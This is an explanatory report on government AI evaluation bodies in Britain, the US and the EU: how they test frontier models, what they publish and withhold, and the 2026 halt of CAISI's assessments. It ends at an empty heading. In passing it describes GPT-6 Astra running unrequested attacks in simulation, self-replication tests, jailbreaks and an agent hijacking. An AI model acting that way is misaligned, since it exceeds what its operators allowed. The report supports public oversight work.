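# Government AI evaluation bodies: what they should publish, how close they should be to security agencies, and how they are funded

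## What are government AI evaluation bodies, and who runs them?

A government AI evaluation body is a public office that tests other organisations' AI models and reports on their abilities, risks and safeguards. The two most prominent are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Both work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither office builds such models or regulates the companies that do, and both can test unreleased models only with the access that companies agree to give.

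An evaluation is a structured test of a model. The evaluators pick an ability that could lead to harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or coaching a beginner in making a chemical weapon. They design tasks that require it, run the model on them under known conditions, and compare its scores with a baseline, usually the performance of people or earlier models. Some evaluations instead measure safeguards, by testing how much effort it takes to get help from a model that its developer has trained to refuse. Others test whether a model does things nobody asked it to do. In 2026 AISI tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the scope of its assignment, and in simulation it sometimes did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

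A good evaluation result does not certify that a system is safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of its methods, AISI considered the science too new for anyone to give confident assurance of a particular system's safety.

### One test, from access to report

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed against a simulated company network. It is fairly typical of the institute's work, though the test was harder than most.

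To evaluate a model, a government body first needs access to it, which the developer gives under a voluntary agreement, meaning one not required by law. OpenAI said in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to enter such agreements with both bodies. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These allow testing before and after a model's public release, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

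AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks was an example of pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a developer releases a model. At that stage the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back, but evaluators have little time. In 2024 AISI described how it managed this by testing in tiers. A light round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and the write-up. Worrying results led to another week or two of tests with more manual work, and large jumps in ability led to several weeks of expert probing. AISI also designed its experiments and drafted its reports before the model arrived, which it compared to preregistration in science. This saves time and leaves less room to pick a convenient reading of the results afterwards.

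What evaluators can learn also depends on which version of the model the developer supplies. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others. If evaluators test only that version and it refuses, they learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. AISI therefore wants a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, alongside the version meant for release. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further itself. Edwards reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. For the December test, AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could get from them.

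The evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer logs the test questions, they could end up in the training data for its next model and spoil the test. AISI has asked for guarantees against such logging. Internally, it gives each company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name and limits access to named groups of staff.

The tasks range from short written questions to long assignments that a model carries out with software tools. Experts may spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model. In "uplift" studies, evaluators compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a tool such as internet search. These studies are the most informative about real use, but they are slow and expensive, so AISI cannot run them for every risk.

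Zero Energy is a cyber range, a mock network on which a model can attempt an attack without touching live systems. AISI built it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security design. It imitates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the set-up:

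- The network has three separate domains of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate, management and research use. Its defences include attack-detection software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators.
- The model starts on an outside machine with a network connection but no login details for the firm's systems.
- Its goal is to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's built-in administrator account, and so gain control of the Windows systems there.

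AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted route to the target. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, shows that Zero Energy has none, so a model has to find a weakness the designers did not plant.

A goal like this is easy to score because the model either recovers the hash or doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, which is a slightly weaker claim because it leaves out unfinished runs. Its median was 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

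Written answers are harder to grade, so experts write a rubric, a second AI model grades the answers against it, and the evaluators calibrate that grader against scores from human experts. An error in the rubric or a bias in the grader affects the score.

Several conditions in the December test helped the attacker. No human security team was watching the network, one of the stronger Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide might have produced stronger results. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation, which seems right. The jump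 from one model to the next on the same range is firmer evidence than the success rate alone.

The last step is the report, which may have several audiences. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists British policymakers, national security partners, the US and other governments, and developers, who can use the findings to fix a model. The Zero Energy results also went to the public, and the NCSC issued a companion post urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. In other cases the developer is the most important reader. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. This account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that the partnership works, though it is specific and not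 especially flattering to the product.

### Why governments test models themselves

Developers already test their own models and publish many of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. Private evaluators also test the models, which raises the question of why a government should do it too.

One argument for government evaluation bodies is that public funding reduces conflicts of interest, because a publicly funded office does not lose a customer when it reports bad results. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given the work of AISI and CAISI, but AI companies can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using it, as Associated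 Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out.

A second argument is that judging whether a model would help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen is easier with knowledge of what attackers can already do, and much of that information is secret. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, has argued that private testers lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Governments also need to understand the technology for their own planning, which is hard if they hear about new capabilities only from the companies selling them.

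A fair objection to the first argument is that under a voluntary agreement the developer can limit a government's access too, so the public evaluator is financially independent but still relies on the developer for access. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised a related doubt with the Associated Press, asking what role is left for government testing if the largest companies set up internal evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. The clearest answer is work that draws on secret information. For other risks, the case for government testing depends more on whether outsiders trust a public office more than a paid contractor.

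### The British and American institutes

The British government established the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Henry de Zoete is its chief executive. On 14 February 2025 it was renamed the AI Security Institute. Its stated mission changed less than its name, from giving governments an "empirical understanding" of the safety of frontier AI to giving them a "scientific understanding" of the risks of advanced AI. Under the new name, its agenda covers cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime, but still includes AI systems that escape human control and AI that manipulates people.

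The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said its main role had stayed more or less the same.

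The body was given its third name in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, throughout because it is still more familiar. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

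Britain's AISI exists to inform governments, while CAISI is mainly industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and represents American interests against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. Arvind Raman, who leads NIST, has been CAISI's acting director since Chris Fall resigned after about three months in the post, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

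### Legal powers, and the European exception

AISI and CAISI cannot block a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. No statute gives AISI such powers. In the United States, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. According to MeriTalk, the order states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make reviews compulsory, but it would give access to the National Security Agency.

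The Commerce Department has stronger tools than its testing center. Financial Express reports that in June 2026 the department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon. The center can't impose such restrictions, but a developer negotiating with it may well have the department's power in mind.

CAISI does not yet have its own statute either. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In late November House Republicans still hoped to pass an AI bill from that summer that would establish it, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026).

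The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. If the documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these enforcement powers. It does not require a licence before release, so even the AI Office does not approve models in advance as a medicines regulator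 approves drugs.

Other governments have institutes closer to the British and American ones. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. South Korea opened one that November inside a state-funded electronics research centre. Canada launched its own the same month under its industry ministry, and it shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American body.

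| Body | Parent department | Legal basis | Power to compel access | Usual audience for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute of its own | None | Developers, UK and allied governments, security partners; the public for some results |
| CAISI (US), now CAISSI | Commerce Department, through NIST | No statute of its own | None | Developers and federal agencies; the public too until a reported halt in June 2026, with at least one later assessment of a Chinese model |
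| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act | Yes, over providers of general-purpose models | The Commission as regulator, and the provider |

### Three choices that affect one another

A government that sets up such a body has to decide whether the body should publish its findings, how closely to tie it to intelligence and security agencies, and how to fund and staff it. These decisions are best considered together because each one limits the others.

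In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian agency, and that analysts doubted this would continue if security agencies had more control over it. Some people, however, told the Associated Press that moving the center closer to the White House could give it more prominence and perhaps more money.

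Secrecy probably also affects who will work at these bodies. AISI has hired from leading industrial and academic laboratories, where researchers build their reputations by publishing, and a job that bars them from publishing and requires a security clearance will appeal to fewer of them. Secrecy also makes findings harder for outsiders to trust, because they cannot check what they never see, but a company will hesitate to hand over an unreleased model unless it trusts the evaluators to keep its secrets.

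Funding also limits what evaluation bodies have to publish or keep secret. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. AISI now needs a harder range, and a body that cannot afford to keep building harder ones will soon be running tests that every new model passes.

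## What do they publish, and what do they withhold?

A single test of a model can produce a public success rate, a private memo to the developer with the steps of an attack, and a secret annex for security officials. An evaluation body can therefore publish part of its work and withhold the rest. From the most open to the most closed, the levels of disclosure are:

- Test software and methods, which show how a body tests but give no scores.
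- Aggregate results, which pool several models and don't give each one's score.
- Named results, which identify the model and show how it did.
- Private reports, which go to the developer and perhaps to other parts of government.
- Classified findings, whose contents are state secrets.

Within months of opening, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It would keep the details of its methods confidential, because a developer who knew them could manipulate the tests. The statement sets no deadline for publication and no minimum share of results, so it leaves most decisions to the institute.

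### Test software and methods

AISI has been more open about its methods than that policy suggests. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free, open-source software package for running evaluations. Inspect gives a model tasks and tools, records what it does, and scores the outcome. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent program when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

Someone who downloads Inspect can see how such a test runs, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps its most sensitive questions private. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Withholding them protects the test's validity and avoids showing people what they would need to learn to do dangerous work.

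Evaluation bodies also publish guidance on how to test well. In July 2026 AISI presented a new Engineering Playbook in Seoul to an international network of evaluation bodies, whose members include Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States. The network had just finished its first joint guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). CAISI's guidance includes a draft on automated benchmarks (standardised tests that software can run and score), which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is meant to make evaluations more valid, more transparent and easier to reproduce.

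This kind of work continued after June 2026, when administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times report. In October, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, issued ten voluntary practices for developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers incidents in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. The practices run from technical controls before training starts to checks on containment before an agent resumes work. The ninth is to notify the government, and the tenth is to share information publicly.

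On 24 November CAISI released a draft on measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February. The title uses "SI" because an executive order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Readers who search for "AI" may miss some of CAISI's recent work.

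DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that CAISI developed with Scale AI, came out between those two documents. Scale builds evaluation tools for governments and businesses, and its partnership with CAISI began in February 2025. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Experts selected the benchmark's 600 questions, which cover topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. DualChem uses ambiguous requests, where the same procedure could make a useful substance or a dangerous one, whereas earlier tests mostly used plainly harmful requests.

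Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway. Scale expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

FedScoop reports these as pooled figures, without a score for each model. Scale keeps the questions private, so the public can't run DualChem. Scale also released the findings, and it would like to build more benchmarks for the government. DualChem doesn't replace a published assessment by CAISI, but it shows that the center's technical work hadn't stopped.

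For this reason, *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* (Head Topics, November 2026) is too broad when it claims that the center has stopped publishing its research findings. It is more precise when it says that the center's regular safety assessments have stopped appearing. Researchers can still learn something from CAISI about how to design an uplift study, but they probably can't find out from it whether a particular new model would help a novice make a weapon.

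### Aggregate results

AISI published its first test results in May 2024 without naming the models. It had tested five models that were already on the market and labelled them by colour, so readers could compare them but could not tell which company had made each one. The main findings were that several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and that all five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its own rules.

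These were anonymised results rather than aggregate ones, since each model had its own scores. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 went further and pooled them. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems and says explicitly that it does not aim to compare particular models or developers. Its main figures describe models up to late 2025:

- In cybersecurity, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, one that typically calls for more than ten years' experience.
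- The length of cyber task that a model could finish without help, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.
- In software, the most advanced models completed more than 40% of tasks that would take a person over an hour. In late 2023 they had managed fewer than 5%.
- Success on AISI's simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously.

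The AI Security Institute says that models beat experts with doctorates by "up to 60%" on chemistry and biology questions. That figure is relative to the experts' score, not a gap in percentage points. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, and the best model scored about 1.6 times as much, or roughly 61%. This is still a large lead, but the test was so hard that the experts got most of it wrong.

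AISI broke through the safeguards of every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. A hospital or bank choosing between AI products would want to know which model was harder to break, but the report pools its results and doesn't identify it. The charts place models by release date, so an informed reader might guess some of them, but not reliably enough to base a purchase on.

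The report also omits details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it may leave out some recent models. An aggregate report like this is most useful to people who want to know how fast AI is improving, such as legislators and defence planners, and much less useful for holding a developer to account.

### Named results

AISI has never settled on one level of disclosure. In late 2024, after the colour-coded results and before the pooled ones, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on pre-release tests of two named models, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2026 it returned to naming models, most visibly in its tests on cyber ranges. The December report on Zero Energy, the mock company network, gave success rates, times and costs for each of the three OpenAI models, and disclosed the test conditions that made the attack easier.

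The other example from 2026 is a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public, so anyone can run it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives the results from a cyber range with a long sequence of steps. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a one-step lead reflects a bigger difference in ability late in the sequence than early in it.

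The two bodies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had told it to and given it network access. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, they also tested its ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, and the model's safeguards did nothing to prevent this.

CAISI began publishing results for named models in earnest with its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. It compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on its own machines instead of using the companies' online services. That can only be true of the models with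 public weights, which include DeepSeek's but not GPT-5 or Opus 4. The DeepSeek results therefore describe the models themselves, without any filters the company may apply to its own service.

NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and downloads of them had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. A model that is easy to jailbreak is a security problem wherever it comes from, but download numbers describe the market.

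### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 1 May 2026, is a better guide to how much a named result can reveal. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and published each score beside those of three named American models. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | Task | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
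| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
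| Overall score | All nine benchmarks | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall score with a technique borrowed from marking school exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, as it would for students and exam questions. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which each 200-point increase triples the odds of success.

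GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which multiplies its odds of solving a task by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then looked for when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek was eight months behind.

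By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was level with American models only about two months old. The difference from CAISI's finding comes largely from the choice of tests. The Chinese model was close to its rivals on familiar public benchmarks but fell well behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond and the two benchmarks whose questions were not public. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or the less familiar tests may happen to measure skills the model lacks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it harder to accuse the center of picking tests that favored American companies. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

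I would still treat "eight months" as approximate, and so should anyone who repeats it.

CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, and DeepSeek's cybersecurity result came from a single benchmark, on which its score was estimated. The report did include a result that favoured the Chinese model, which cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

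Most of what the report omits is material an outsider would need to repeat the work. PortBench's tasks are not public, and CAISI promised to describe PortBench and the scoring method more fully later. The evaluation also covers only ability and cost, so it gives no figures for how well DeepSeek V4 Pro resists jailbreaks.

### Has CAISI named Chinese models more than American ones?

Besides the two DeepSeek evaluations, CAISI published one of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, which measured in part how closely the model's answers followed Communist Party talking points. CAISI also published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, which found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models but resisted jailbreaks better than those of other Chinese open-weight models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, after the reported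 halt. A letter to the Commerce Department from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites the NIST page that announced the assessment.

All five are about Chinese models. CAISI does not appear to have published a comparable report on any American model since it took that name in June 2025, although its predecessor published two with AISI.

These reports include American models for comparison, but readers learn much less about the weaknesses of particular American models than about those of particular Chinese ones. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report scores each American model's capabilities separately. However, the summary of the 2025 safeguard tests gives one combined figure for the American reference models, and the Kimi K3 results, as TechInformed reports them, name the Chinese models but average the leading American ones.

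Policy explains part of this. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for federal evaluation of foreign AI systems. Access is another reason. CAISI can download open-weight Chinese models without permission, but it tests unreleased American models under agreements with companies that have secrets to protect. Those agreements can't be the whole explanation, though, because AISI also relies on voluntary access and has published named results on OpenAI's models.

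### What "more than 40 evaluations" means

News reports and advocates often mention that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. The figure comes from NIST's 5 May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and counts every evaluation CAISI had completed, whether or not it published the results. NIST says some were of advanced models that were still unreleased, and those evaluations are very unlikely to have had public reports.

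The wording suggests an even narrower meaning, because NIST refers to "such evaluations" directly after describing the testing that its agreements with developers make possible. If the phrase covers only that testing, the total may not include the evaluations of Chinese models. Either way, the public had seen reports on only a handful of models by then, so most of what CAISI had learned stayed with the government and the companies.

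The announcement did not stay on the department's website for long. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* found on 11 May that the link no longer worked, though NIST had also emailed the announcement.

### Private reports and developers' system cards

Most of the detail in an evaluation goes to the developer. AISI might say in a public report that it got past a model's safeguards, but it can include the prompts it used in the private one. Public knowledge of CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, for example, comes from OpenAI's account.

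Findings also reach the public through system cards, which developers write and publish themselves. The developer therefore decides how much of an outside evaluator's report to include and how to word it. A card may give specific results, or say little more than which areas a government body tested, as Anthropic's did for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. An evaluator could object to a misleading summary or publish its own, but it depends on the same developer for access to the next model.

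The phrase "tested by AISI" in a system card is evidence that a test took place, but not that the model passed. Under its 2024 policy, the AI Safety Institute did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to companies and took no responsibility for their release decisions. Readers of a system card that summarizes an AISI test should look for AISI's own report on the same model and, if there isn't one, treat the summary as the developer's account.

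### Classified findings

At the most closed level, the public may know that testing happens but not what it covers. NIST said in May 2026 that its new agreements supported testing in classified environments. Staff from other parts of the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. The announcement includes no tasks, thresholds or scores from this work.

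Classification is stricter than commercial confidentiality because a company can agree to release its own secrets but not the government's. Its engineers may also need security clearances to read a finding about their own model. If CAISI publishes nothing about a new model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, found a serious one or never tested the model.

### Confidentiality in EU law

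Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office has confidentiality rules for this work set out in an AI statute. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in doing so. It protects trade secrets and source code in particular, along with public and national security interests and the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits. The same rule covers documents that providers of general-purpose models hand over.

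The duty of confidentiality doesn't stop the Commission from exchanging information with national authorities or issuing warnings, and the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. The protection of trade secrets also has an exception for disclosures that European law already allows, such as those a whistleblower makes to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

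Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models but does not require it to publish the results. The Act does require a public list of the general-purpose models that the Commission classes as posing systemic risk. Anyone can request a test report under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

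## How did the United States come to stop publishing its assessments in 2026?

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with separate scores for named Chinese and American models. Less than six weeks later, the press reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to stop publishing assessments of this kind. Official announcements, letters and court filings confirm many of the surrounding events, but the evidence for the instruction itself comes from unnamed people who spoke to a reporter.

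| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Documented |
| By 11 May | The announcement disappears from the government's website | Documented |
| May | White House officials tell CAISI to remove the announcement | Unnamed sources |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Documented |
| By 9 June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
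| 26 June | A Republican senator asks the White House to let CAISI publish | Documented |
| July | CAISI and AISI release a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 | Documented |
| 3 August | A White House official tells reporters that a testing framework is finished, but won't reveal its contents | Unnamed official; a later government index lists a framework dated 31 July |
| 1 September | A nonprofit sues to see the framework | Documented |
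| 30 October | The government withholds every record it found | Documented |

### The missing announcement

The link to NIST's announcement was dead within six days. The Commerce Department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, carried by Hindustan Times, partly explains the removal. It cites people familiar with the matter, who said that White House officials had instructed CAISI to take the announcement down. The administration was then still working on its executive order about the security of advanced AI.

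Removing the page did little to keep the announcement secret, because NIST had already emailed it. Testing seems to have continued, since two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that the center was still evaluating frontier models. But about a month before the White House stopped the assessments, it was deciding what CAISI could tell the public, if the Journal's sources are right. It had also forced out the center's new director in April, days after he started.

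### The June instruction

Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. According to the Journal's sources, within about a week of the signing, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order. Cairncross heads a White House office that coordinates cyber policy. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so he is not part of its ordinary chain of command.

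No written instruction to stop publishing has come to light. The Journal reported both that officials had "asked" CAISI to stop and that they had "told" it to, and gave no date for the instruction or for the end of the halt. The halt sounds temporary, since it lasts while the government implements an order whose main deadlines fell within 60 days. But the order also requires agencies to maintain the classified process once they have built it, so officials could argue that implementation never finishes.

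Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House about the halt later in June. Budd (2026) pointed out that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the new cyber assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI's reports also contained cyber results, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on difficult hacking challenges, and officials may not have wanted a civilian office to publish the kind of finding they had just put under the director's control. That would explain withholding cyber scores, but not results on science questions or Chinese propaganda.

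The account of the instruction is credible but thinly sourced. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied it in the statement the Journal quoted. She called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross's work. Budd's letter isn't independent confirmation, because it cites the Journal's story. The best support for the account is that CAISI's regular assessments then stopped appearing.

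### What stopped and what continued

The Journal's sources said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, although it had stopped publishing its assessments. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department forced the company to take its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline on 12 June. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, but Transformer judged that the center's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

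The public didn't learn CAISI's findings from the developers either. According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found nothing that AISI had missed or whether its findings stayed private.

The halt apparently didn't cover guidance on how to test models, since CAISI kept issuing it through the autumn. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July is harder to explain, because the instruction, as the Journal's sources described it, covered model assessments with no exception for foreign models. Officials may have allowed this one because the model was Chinese, or because AISI was a partner and could have published its own results anyway. Either way, in the months after June CAISI may have been publishing fewer assessments, and only with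 permission, rather than none at all.

CAISI's own reports had been about Chinese models, so Americans also lost less information about American models than the news coverage might suggest. The administration had called for that work in its AI Action Plan, which may be why members of both parties objected to the halt.

### Where the people involved stood

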